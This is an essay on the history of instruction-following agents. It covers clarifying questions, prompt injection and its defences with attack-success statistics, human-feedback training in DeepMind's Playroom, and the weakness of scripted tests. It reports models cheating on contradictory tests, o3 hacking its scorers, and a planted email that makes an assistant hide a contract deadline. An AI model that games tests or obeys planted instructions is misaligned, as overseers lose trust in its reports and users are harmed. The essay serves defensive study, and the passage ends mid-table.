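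The evidence on asking is less direct. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less on contradictory tests when they could stop and call for a person. This suggests that the models often noticed the conflict, and that reporting it depended on having a way to do so. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing hard tasks but worse at asking permission, which points to a similar gap between competence and asking.

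Neither result measures how often an agent asks about a missing detail, which is harder to notice than a contradiction. If a user asks for a program that sorts customers by name and doesn't say whether to use first names or surnames, the program runs either way and no error message flags the choice.

Training could easily discourage agents from asking questions. Suppose an agent guesses the intended meaning correctly 75% of the time and gets a reward of 1 for passing a test. Guessing earns 0.75 on average. If nobody is there to answer and a question ends the attempt, asking earns 0. If a simulated user answers correctly and each question carries a penalty of 0.1, asking earns 0.9, which is more than guessing. The agents that Nguyen and colleagues built learned to ask because an adviser was present during training and a teacher showed them when to consult it. A coding agent that trains alone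 against a fixed set of tests has no adviser or teacher.

The claim that pretraining taught agents to infer what a speaker meant, but didn't give them the habit of asking, is probably broadly right, though there is little evidence for the second part. A fair test would give agents pairs of tasks that are identical except that one version lacks an important detail, and count how often they ask, guess silently, or state their assumption and continue. Without the complete versions, an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score.

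## Keeping the user's instruction apart from everything else the agent reads

To work out what a speaker meant, an agent has to know which words are the speaker's. The agents of 2017 and 2018 could hardly get this wrong. AGILE's policy received the grid as a picture and the instruction through a separate input. In the version that read the instruction as a plain sequence, a language network turned it into two sets of numbers, γ and β, for each layer of the vision network. The layer then computed

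output = ReLU((1 + γ) × features + β)

where the features came from the picture and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Moving a block changed the features, but only the instruction could change γ and β. If somebody had painted a new command across the grid, the network would have processed it as an odd pattern of pixels.

Bahdanau and colleagues didn't present this as a safety feature. Some of the protection also came from how little language the agents knew. The agent in DeepMind's virtual room knew only the few dozen words it had learned from its instructions, so it couldn't have read or obeyed a sign on the wall.

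In the 2018 agenda, Leike and colleagues argued for the design on safety grounds. Instructions like AGILE's would arrive through a separate, privileged channel, which they said should be "easier to protect and harder to spoof" than the agent's observations. They gave the argument one sentence and didn't test it, but they still anticipated the danger that an agent might find a false instruction in the world it observes.

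Some early agents already read text from their environment as well as the user's instruction, so the two were less separate. Agents that play text games read descriptions of their surroundings, and the web agents in World of Bits and MiniWoB++ read buttons, labels and messages. To forward Bob's message to Alice, for example, an agent had to match words in the request with words on the page. But the researchers had made or recorded the pages, so the agents were unlikely to encounter text that someone had planted to take control of them.

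### One stream of tokens

Where an early policy π(a | s, c) had a separate input for the instruction, a language model computes the probability of the next token from all the tokens before it:

π(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

The developer's instructions, the user's request, and the web pages and files the agent has opened are all in one sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₙ. Special tokens mark where each message starts and who it came from, but they are part of the same sequence. Nothing in this structure stops a sentence on a web page from having the same effect as a request from the user, so the model has to learn to treat the two differently.

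In prompt injection, an attacker takes advantage of this by writing text that changes what an agent does when the agent reads it. The injection is indirect when the text is in something the agent opens while working for somebody else, such as an email or a code repository. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An agent that complies may be trying to follow instructions but mistaken about who gave them, rather than exploiting a flaw in its reward.

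### Training models to rank their instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to restore the boundary by training. They compared language models to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges, and proposed that models rank the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then any in a tool's output. A model should ignore a lower-ranking instruction that conflicts with a higher one and follow it otherwise.

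They made training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction. To simplify the web browsing case, they treated every instruction in a search result as one to ignore. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write planted instructions that would confuse the first.

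Wallace and colleagues' training made GPT-3.5 Turbo more robust on all their main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved robustness by up to 34% against kinds of attack they had left out of training, including instructions planted in the output of tools other than the browser. Explaining the ranking in writing, without the training, worked much less well. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to detect this. Wallace and colleagues also expected powerful attacks to keep working.

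They credited operating systems and defences against database attacks, and didn't cite the 2018 agenda. (Reimar Leike, one of the lead authors, is a different person from Jan Leike.) They also suggested giving each level its own embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. This would bring the model a little closer to AGILE's separate input, since the network's representation of each word would include the source of the text.

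*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a refined version of the ranking that has five levels and accounts for the severity of a violation in training. Another method, StruQ, trains a model on inputs that use delimiters to separate instructions from data.

All of these depend on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a model give more influence to text with a privileged label, and that attackers have forged such labels. The 2018 agenda had expected the instruction channel to be hard to spoof. In a single stream of tokens, an attacker can imitate the label unless the surrounding software prevents it.

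Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

### Warnings and markers

Developers can also mark untrusted text or warn the model about it without further training. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, compared several such defences on agents that work through a command line. They planted instructions in places such as files, file names and terminal output. These are the average attack success rates for five models, on tasks and attacks chosen because the agents were especially vulnerable to them:

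| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| A warning not to follow planted instructions | 14.3% |
| Markers around everything the agent reads, showing its source | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing what the agent reads | 41.9% |
| A separate safety classifier | 43.8–44.0% |

Paraphrasing made two of the five models more vulnerable, perhaps because a planted instruction can survive rewording. The warning raised one Gemini model's rate of completing the user's task by 42.4 percentage points but lowered Gemma-3-12B's by 16.9.

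Newer models benefit similarly from warnings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, covers 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download. On the first of two tests, attacks succeeded between 0.0% and 43.4% of the time. Reflection then added a short policy stating that tool outputs are data and that only the user's request is a trusted source of intent. The highest rate fell to 5.2%, and no model's performance on ordinary tasks fell by more than 5.2 points. On the second test, the highest rate fell from 45.4% to 11.6%.

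These tests used one fixed attack that didn't adapt to the model or the policy. Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack its Beam model with an automated system that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but repeated attempts could still get through in most scenarios. Gray Swan ran Beam in different software, so the result is only weak evidence about the policy itself, but it does show how much more an attacker can achieve by trying repeatedly.

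### How vulnerable are current models?

The largest public test is a competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with several AI companies and government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt.

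Even 0.5% can add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5% and 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. For example, VentureBeat reports that on a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the first attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

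Anthropic's later models do considerably better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem might never be solved, and Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, quotes a security researcher calling it an "unresolved problem". More capable models don't automatically resist planted instructions better. In the INFUSE tests, GPT-5 followed them 26.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

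### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of actions

Developers can build the boundary into the software around the model instead of relying on the model to respect it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an invoice to the address in a supplier's latest email. Before opening anything, the agent writes a plan to find the email, extract the address, and send the invoice. A separate model then reads the email and can return only an address. Text in the email can't add another step to the plan, such as deleting the user's files.

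Leike and colleagues had suggested a similar division in 2018, in which one part of the agent produces a plan for the user to review and another carries it out. They wanted to make agents easier to trust, and they didn't mention planted instructions in that passage. They also argued that blocking an action can work better than penalising it heavily, since an agent may accept a penalty if it expects a larger reward later.

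A fixed plan doesn't stop the email from supplying an attacker's address. Information flow control can help by recording where each piece of data came from and checking it against rules before the agent acts. One rule might forbid sending private files to an address from an untrusted source. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses this approach to prevent indirect prompt injection "deterministically", meaning without depending on the model's judgement. But in the invoice example, the rule would also block what the user asked for, unless the user approved the address first.

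Dziemian and colleagues support designs of this kind, partly because the same attacks work on many models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against the other models, which suggests a shared weakness.

### When a document should give instructions

Many critics of strict separation argue that it would make agents useless. People ask agents to install a program by following its manual, or to work through a to-do list, and an agent that ignored every instruction in a document couldn't do either. Wallace and colleagues accepted the general point, writing that a model that never followed lower-ranking instructions would be much worse at following instructions overall.

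The objection holds against a ban on obeying documents, but an agent can still keep track of who has authority over what. It can follow a manual's steps for installing a program because the user asked for the program, but this doesn't give the manual any authority over the user's email. The navigation agent in *Help, Anna!* already worked roughly this way, following an adviser's directions towards a goal that somebody else had set. Its adviser was always honest, so the agent never had to check whether the directions served that goal.

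That question is hard when the document giving the advice may be malicious. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as steps the task required, and carried them out alongside the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so many of those users would have had little reason to suspect anything. A fixed plan would stop this, but an agent often can't write the plan for installing a program until it has read the manual. For such tasks, the agent should probably let the document guide steps that are easy to undo, and ask the user before any step that would be harmful if the document were malicious.

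Documents can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted every planted command to override its task, and GPT-4o resisted 70% of them, but falsified content fooled GPT-4o every time. A separate channel for the user's instructions wouldn't have prevented those errors, because the model has to rely on the document for the facts.

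## Imitation, then human feedback, then human judges

DeepMind's Playroom project trained instruction-following agents roughly the way companies later trained language model assistants. Between 2020 and 2022, its researchers trained agents to imitate people, improved them with human feedback, and asked people to judge the results. The project's first paper, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, argues for starting with imitation.

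### Why feedback is wasted on a beginner

Suppose a person watches an agent's attempts and says only whether each one succeeded. An untrained agent told to put a toy helicopter in a box will fail nearly every time, and a long run of "no" gives no hint about which failures came closer. Information theory puts a limit on what such verdicts can teach. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a verdict carries at most this many bits of information about its behaviour:

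H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A verdict on an agent that succeeds half the time provides at most 1 bit of information. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the limit falls to about 0.011 bits, so a person would have to judge almost 90 attempts to provide as much information. At a minute per attempt, the first success would take nearly 17 hours on average.

An untrained agent also gets its feedback in the wrong situations. The researchers explain this with a standard result called the performance difference lemma:

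V* − V = Σₛ π*(s) Σₐ (π*(a | s) − π(a | s)) Q(s, a)

V* and V are the average results of an expert and of the agent, and π*(s) is how often the expert is in state s. The bracket compares how likely each is to take action a there, and Q(s, a) is how well the agent does after taking it. The gap between V* and V therefore depends on what the agent would do in the states an expert visits. A person putting the helicopter in the box spends much of the time holding it near the box, but an agent that never picks it up gets no practice or feedback in that position. If the agent chose actions exactly as the expert does, every term would be zero. This is the argument for building a behavioural prior by imitation first and collecting feedback once the agent succeeds often enough to learn from it.

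The argument for starting from imitation is weaker if people compare attempts instead of passing or failing them, because they can still rank two failed attempts. Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari agents from scratch. The Playroom researchers cite that work, but they expected an untrained agent to go a long time without improving even with comparisons. They didn't test this, and they may have been too pessimistic for a single short task. Their own agents had to handle a huge variety of instructions, which makes the case for starting from imitation much stronger.

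### Setters and solvers

To get behaviour worth imitating, the researchers paired people up in the Playroom. One person, the setter, saw a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looked around the room, and typed an instruction. The other, the solver, carried it out. In one game, the solver lifted a keyboard near a magenta table when the setter probably meant an aeroplane. The players recorded 610,608 episodes of up to two minutes each, about two years of play in total, and the setters typed 320,144 different instructions.

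The agent learned partly by behavioural cloning from these recordings. Extra prediction tasks trained it to connect words with what it saw. One task was to predict whether an instruction and an image came from the same episode.

Alongside the cloning, the agent practised in the Playroom for a reward from a discriminator, a network that learned to tell recordings of people from recordings of the agent. (AGILE had adapted the same method two years earlier.) The reward was

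r = −log(1 − D)

where D is the probability it assigned to the recording being of a person. A D of 0.9 earns about 2.3, and a D of 0.1 earns about 0.1. The instructions came from a copy of the agent playing the setter or, in half of the practice episodes, from a replay of what a human setter had done.

A small experiment supports the argument that an untrained agent needs more than a reward. The task was to put a named object on a bed. An agent with the discriminator's reward but no behavioural cloning never improved on its random starting point. An agent trained with cloning alone seemed to put objects on the bed regardless of which one the instruction named. Combining the two gave reasonable results.

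On the full range of instructions, people watched recordings and judged whether each solver had succeeded:

| Agent | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning only | 20% |
| With the extra prediction tasks | 37% |
| With practice on the discriminator's reward | 47% |
| With replayed human setters as well | 57% |

Human solvers succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the best agent succeeded 59% of the time when people gave it instructions live. It could also combine familiar words in new ways. After the researchers removed every orange duck from one agent's training data, it could still lift an orange duck on request almost as well as an agent trained with them.

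Much of this training method turned out to be unnecessary. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021), the team moved to a larger set of rooms, the Playhouse, and collected nearly three years of play. They dropped the discriminator and trained the agent by imitation plus one prediction task. The new agent succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, about 75% of the human rate.

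The same paper shows how much a prior can reduce the human teaching needed later. The agent couldn't follow an instruction to "clear" a table or shelf, because nobody had used the word in its training data. About an hour of demonstrations brought it close to the best performance it could reach. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues' figures for BabyAI imply that teaching an agent one simple task from scratch would take hundreds of hours. The comparison favors the Playhouse agent, though, because it doesn't count the three years of play already collected to train that agent.

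### Marking moments within an episode

Imitation copies people's skills but also their mistakes, including typing errors and lapses of attention. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) therefore added human feedback. People watched recordings and clicked to mark when the solver made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and wandering into another room a negative one. Knocking over other objects also counted as a mistake, so the marks covered side effects that a check on the duck's position would miss. The researchers collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

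In Atari, Ibarz and colleagues had asked people to compare two short clips. Two five-minute episodes in different houses, with different instructions, are much harder to compare, so the Playhouse team compared moments within one episode. Their reward model gives a utility U(t) to everything that has happened up to time t. For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, training makes this loss small:

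−log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) if all the marks between them are positive

−log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) if all the marks between them are negative

σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as it does in InstructGPT's reward model. Training skips any pair of moments that has both kinds of mark between them.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

rₜ = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Suppose the utility rises from 0 to 1 when the agent picks up the duck, returns to 0 when it drops the duck, rises to 1 when it picks the duck up again, and reaches 2 when the duck is on the shelf. The rewards are +1, −1, +1 and +1, which add up to 2, the same as if the agent had never dropped the duck. Discounting aside, an agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck, provided the model always gives the same situation the same utility.

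The researchers also made artificial failures by pairing some recordings with an instruction from a different episode. A reward model that only recognised competent-looking movement would score these recordings too highly, so the model had to learn to take the instruction into account. Luo and colleagues later found that Robometer could fail to do this when it rewarded a robot for opening the wrong drawer.

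The agent started from the imitation-trained policy and practised on replayed human instructions while it continued to train on human recordings. In live tests it succeeded 89% of the time, which Abramson and colleagues describe as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another. The feedback helped more than a bigger network did. An agent trained with feedback that had 71 million parameters beat an imitation-only agent with 165 million.

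The reward model stayed fixed while each agent trained. This had gone badly wrong in Atari, but here people's verdicts improved along with the modelled reward. Continued imitation probably helped by keeping the agent close to behaviour that people had marked. For instructions to build towers, the researchers also collected feedback on the improved agent, retrained the reward model, and trained a second agent, which did better than both the first agent and human players.

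When instructions were replayed from recordings, the setter couldn't answer the agent's questions. The guidelines called for a positive mark for relevant questions, such as whether the setter meant the white ball or the red one, so during practice the agent could be rewarded for asking without ever learning to use the reply. The researchers tried replacing the recordings with a trained setter agent. The resulting solvers did as well in live tests as those trained with recordings, but worse on a set of harder instructions.

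### Good with the script, bad with people

For quick checks during development, the team wrote six scripted tests, with instructions such as "Put the X next to the Y" and code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. In the 2022 study, they also took an agent with the same behavioural prior and trained it further on the six tests, using that code as the reward. The agent did well on the tests but scored poorly when people judged it on a broader set of instructions that other people had given.

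This is one of the clearest early warnings about training agents on whatever is easy to check. The team had predicted the problem a year earlier, when *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* warned that if scripted tests were used as rewards, their faults would make agents less robust and less natural. The faults were ordinary ones, such as a colour-naming script that might accept "blue" but reject "cyan". A script for "lift" has to define how high is high enough, and whether a table must be lifted as high as a cup. Correcting the counting script could change an agent's score by as much as 30%.

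But the experiment doesn't establish that bad scripts caused the failure. The two kinds of agent differed in both the source of their rewards and the instructions they practised on. The script-trained agent practised on six templates, while the agent trained on human feedback practised on the full variety of human requests. Abramson and colleagues suggest that the script-trained agent couldn't generalise to that variety. A perfect script for the same six tasks might have produced much the same result. Separating the two explanations would require training an agent on human feedback for only the six templates.

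Transfer in the other direction was much better. The agent trained on human feedback never received a scripted reward, yet it improved on all six scripted tests and roughly doubled its success rate at placing one object next to another.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), from the same team, measured how well cheaper tests predict what people think of an agent when they deal with it live. The researchers ranked their agents by each measure and compared the rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

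| Measure | Rank correlation with live human verdicts |
|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts human actions | 0.46 |
| Scripted tests | 0.64 |
| People judging replayed scenarios | 0.81 |

The first measure does badly partly because it gives every action equal weight. People in the Playhouse do nothing much of the time, and predicting that correctly counts as much as predicting the moment they grasp the right object. In the 2021 study, human judges always rated the agent worse when training stopped at this measure's best value than when training continued for longer.

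For the third measure, the researchers replay a recorded episode up to the instruction, then let the agent take over. People watch and mark whether it succeeds. This takes less than a sixth of the human time that live testing does and gives every agent the same instructions. In live tests, people tended to give easier instructions to weaker agents, which made those agents look better than they were. The correlations all come from variants of one design, so they may not carry over to very different agents.

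Human judging has faults too. Average players passed only about 73% of the replayed scenarios, partly because some judges failed them for minor mistakes. Replaying scenarios also can't test a conversation, since nobody is there to reply once the agent takes over.

In 2020, the team had tried replacing the human judges with a network trained on human verdicts about human players. Its estimated success rates for different agents closely tracked the real ones. On individual episodes by the best agent, however, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was only 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Errors on single episodes can cancel out when the aim is to rank agents, but in training, an agent can learn to repeat behavior that the network wrongly marks as successful.

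### Which came first

OpenAI researchers used the same order of steps for language models slightly earlier. In September 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues published *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. They trained a language model to imitate summaries that people had written, trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries, and then used reinforcement learning. The first Playroom paper, published that December, argued for this order but reported only the imitation stage. OpenAI applied all the steps to general requests with InstructGPT in March 2022, and the Playhouse agent trained on human feedback followed that November.

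This order predates all of this work. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents first on demonstrations and then on human preferences. In 2017, Shi and colleagues combined imitation with programmed rewards on web pages.

The two groups seem to have reached the recipe largely separately, from shared earlier work. The 2020 Playroom paper cites Christiano and colleagues but not Stiennon and colleagues. It also thanks Jan Leike, who had worked on both Christiano's paper and the Atari one, so the groups may have exchanged more ideas in conversation than the citations show. InstructGPT cites the Playroom paper once, in a list of navigation work that also includes AGILE. By late 2022, the Playroom group was drawing on OpenAI's work. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites both OpenAI papers and explains why their method of comparing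 two responses had to change.

This order was also much easier to follow with language models. The Playroom team had to pay people to produce every example of behaviour, while a language model gets most of its prior from pretraining on existing text, before anyone writes a demonstration for it.

Game researchers later took this method explicitly from language models and applied it to agents again. Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained an agent to imitate people playing a console game, then used preferences to make it favour one of the ways those people played. They compared the imitation-trained agent to a language model before alignment, which can do many things but doesn't reliably do the one its user wants.

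### Tests that reject good code

Evaluation has become a problem again with coding agents. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading benchmark, gives an agent a problem report from a real software project and runs tests on its fix. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

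The second fault closely resembles the script that accepts "blue" and rejects "cyan". Whoever writes a test has one solution in mind, and the test may require details of it that the problem report never mentioned. People had screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair ones, so anticipating every valid answer is evidently hard even for experts who are looking for unfair tests. The first fault had less of a parallel in the Playhouse, where the researchers kept their test scenarios out of the training data.

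The coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026. It grades a change on whether the project's maintainer, the person responsible for the code, would merge it. This moves from scripted tests towards human judgement, as the Playhouse team did in 2022. A maintainer might reject a change that passes every test because it is hard to read or alters unrelated files, and might accept a good fix that fails the tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a FrontierCode 2.0 score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

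That score doesn't measure how much tests and maintainers disagree, because it doesn't show how many of the rejected changes would have passed ordinary tests. Measuring the disagreement would require both test results and maintainers' judgments on the same changes, just as the Playhouse team collected both automatic and human evaluations for its agents. An automatic grader that replaces the maintainer also needs to be compared with maintainers' judgments on the same changes.

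### From the Playhouse to SIMA 2

DeepMind's later game agents combine programmed rewards with human judges. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA, which follows instructions in more than ten 3D environments, including commercial games and the Playhouse. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. Commercial games don't report whether a player has obeyed an arbitrary instruction, so the researchers detected some successes from on-screen text and had people judge others from video.

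SIMA's successor, described in *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025), is a version of Google's Gemini model. It first learns to imitate human play, some of it from pairs in which one person set tasks for the other to solve. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards from programs that check whether it has completed a task or answered a question correctly. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and came close to human players.

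The behavioural-prior argument still held for these agents, because pretraining had taught the models a great deal about objects such as campfires and axes but very little about which keys to press. Without training on game actions, the small Gemini model that SIMA 2 started from succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded on 7.0%.

SIMA 2's results fit the view that the script-trained Playhouse agent of 2022 did badly largely because of its six narrow templates. SIMA 2 also trained on programmed rewards, but they covered a wide range of tasks, many of them suggested by people exploring the games. Its improvement over its predecessor was about as large when people judged the videos as when programs did. The comparison doesn't settle the question, because SIMA 2 differs from the Playhouse agent in too many ways. Bolton and colleagues had also made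 their automatic tests stricter. Some require the evidence of success to stay on screen for several seconds, and others limit how much the agent may do after finishing, so an agent that reaches the right state by accident is less likely to pass.

The SIMA 2 researchers used Gemini as the judge where no program could check the result. In ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, a Gemini model scored recordings of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100 against a rubric, and a score of 50 or more counted as success. The researchers had adjusted the rubric to agree with a small set of human preferences. SIMA 2 at first passed less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed every task, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

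Those scores are weak evidence by themselves, because the same judge provided both the training signal and the final scores. An agent that had learned to fool the judge would produce the same rising curve. In a more convincing test, another Gemini model chose the practice tasks, and the researchers then gave the trained agent instructions themselves to see how far it could get in the game. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

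## Why some lessons were passed on and others were not

DeepMind's Playroom researchers could build on their own findings because the company kept making agents for virtual worlds. OpenAI and Anthropic built their agents on language models, so they could learn from the early agents only through published papers or researchers who changed jobs. Which lessons seemed worth learning also changed, because agents stopped learning language from scratch and, for several years, the most prominent models did little besides write text.

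### Researchers who moved

Jan Leike is the clearest link between the two periods. After a PhD in reinforcement learning theory and a short fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he joined DeepMind, where he co-wrote AGILE, the Atari study and the 2018 agenda. He moved to OpenAI in 2021, according to Wikipedia. The InstructGPT paper lists him and Ryan Lowe as team leads, and he also worked on ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. In June 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever began leading OpenAI's Superalignment team. He moved to Anthropic in May 2024, and by December 2025 he was co-leading its Alignment Science team.

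Along with the aim of the 2018 agenda, Leike probably brought OpenAI the idea of using AI to help people oversee AI. In 2018, the idea was that agents would help a person judge another agent's work. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said his team wanted to hand as many of its own alignment tasks as possible to an automated system, which it would first have to align. It would be surprising if the two plans were unrelated, though their similarity doesn't prove that the second grew out of the first.

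Leike wasn't the only one. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the Atari study, now runs Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, another co-author, and Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the 2018 agenda, helped write DeepMind's *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021). So all three companies had people who knew first-hand how agents exploit a reward. OpenAI already knew about reward hacking when METR found o3 hacking its scorers, because it had published the best-known example, the CoastRunners boat, on its blog nine years earlier, in 2016.

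These careers are much weaker evidence that any particular finding was passed on. For example, they don't show whether anyone at OpenAI remembered that a reward model that had worked for one Atari agent failed when a new agent trained on it from scratch.

### From text games to language model agents

Karthik Narasimhan connects the two periods in a different way. In 2015 he and two colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to play text games, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. He was also the second author of OpenAI's 2018 paper on GPT-1, its first GPT language model. Shunyu Yao, who became his student at Princeton, describes in his doctoral thesis, *Language Agents* (2024), how they started. Yao told Narasimhan that GPT-2 looked promising and "should just solve text games", and Narasimhan said "Sure." Yao said in a podcast interview, *Language Agents: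 From Reasoning to Acting*, that he only really got into language models after meeting Narasimhan. The influence is well documented, but it isn't clear how much of the idea came from each of them.

Yao calls CALM the first agent built on a language model. The text game Zork recognises 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them useless. Yao and his colleagues trained GPT-2 further on records of people playing text games so that it could suggest a short list of sensible commands at each step. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose among the suggestions.

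They then tested whether that second kind of network used the meaning of the text by replacing every description and command with a hash, a string of characters that identifies a text but carries none of its meaning. Across 12 games, the average score rose from 21% to 25%. The network had been memorising each game and using the words only as labels.

Navigation researchers had found something similar in 2019, when they withheld the instructions from their agents and the agents still did surprisingly well. It isn't clear whether either group knew of the other's test, so they may have learned the lesson independently. Yao writes that such results led him to look for agents that reason in words and for more realistic settings to test them in. This is one of the few cases where a researcher explains in print how an early agent's failure changed the design of later ones.

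### Who cited whom

Leike's role in InstructGPT makes the paper's treatment of AGILE rather odd. AGILE's reward model took instructions as input, as InstructGPT's does, yet Ouyang and colleagues mention AGILE only alongside the first Playroom paper, as work on navigation. That describes both poorly, since Bahdanau and colleagues' agent arranged blocks, and the Playroom agents moved toys around and answered questions.

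One of the team leads had co-written AGILE, so ignorance can't explain why the paper gave that work only one vague clause. Perhaps whoever wrote the sentence was summarising a neighbouring field in a hurry. Either way, the example shows that a missing citation elsewhere is weak evidence of what the researchers knew.

InstructGPT is also an example of a lesson that was passed on but only partly applied. Ouyang and colleagues cite the Atari study, which had found that feedback should continue throughout training, and explain that they could keep repeating their last two steps, collecting new comparisons on the current best model each time. In practice, most of their comparisons came from models trained only by imitation, and some from models trained on the reward. Kenton and colleagues had given a likely reason the year before. Updating the reward model continuously is hard because researchers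 have to balance how fast it changes against how fast the agent learns, so an earlier OpenAI team had preferred to make corrections in batches.

Kenton and colleagues cite the 2018 agenda, the Atari study and the work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but not AGILE or the Playroom paper, although both came out of DeepMind. Wallace and colleagues' paper on the instruction hierarchy does not cite the 2018 agenda.

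There are counterexamples. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) cites the survey by Luketina and colleagues and a 2022 paper on inferring rewards from language. The 2022 paper's authors include Daniel Fried and Dan Klein, who had built pragmatic listeners in 2017, and Anca Dragan, who had worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The 2024 CLIPS paper cites that older work as its foundation.

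Yao's thesis also refers to the early agents, but mainly as a contrast. One figure shows BabyAI and World of Bits as typical benchmarks with artificial text, few possible actions and short tasks. Yao clearly knew the work and was reacting to it, so the link is real, but a citation count would make it look like an endorsement.

In these papers, the alignment researchers mostly cited early work on learning and correcting a reward, and said little about the instruction-following agents. These are far too few papers to support a general claim about the field.

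### Language before actions

Andrej Karpathy, who co-wrote the World of Bits paper, called the project "way too early" in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He had doubted that playing games would lead to general AI and wanted an agent that could do office work on real web pages, something like an accountant. But agents that clicked at random earned too few rewards to learn from, however much computing power they used. He now thinks researchers first needed the representations a language model acquires in pretraining.

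Yao reached much the same conclusion in his essay *The Second Half* (2025). He describes OpenAI's early plan as turning computers and the internet into environments, then solving them with clever reinforcement learning. The plan produced good results in the video game Dota and with robotic hands, but never came close to working for computer use. He thinks the plan lacked priors, meaning what an agent already knows when reinforcement learning begins.

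His own experiments with CALM provide a small test of this. These are average scores on 28 games that CALM had not trained on:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| CALM with GPT-2 | 9.4% |
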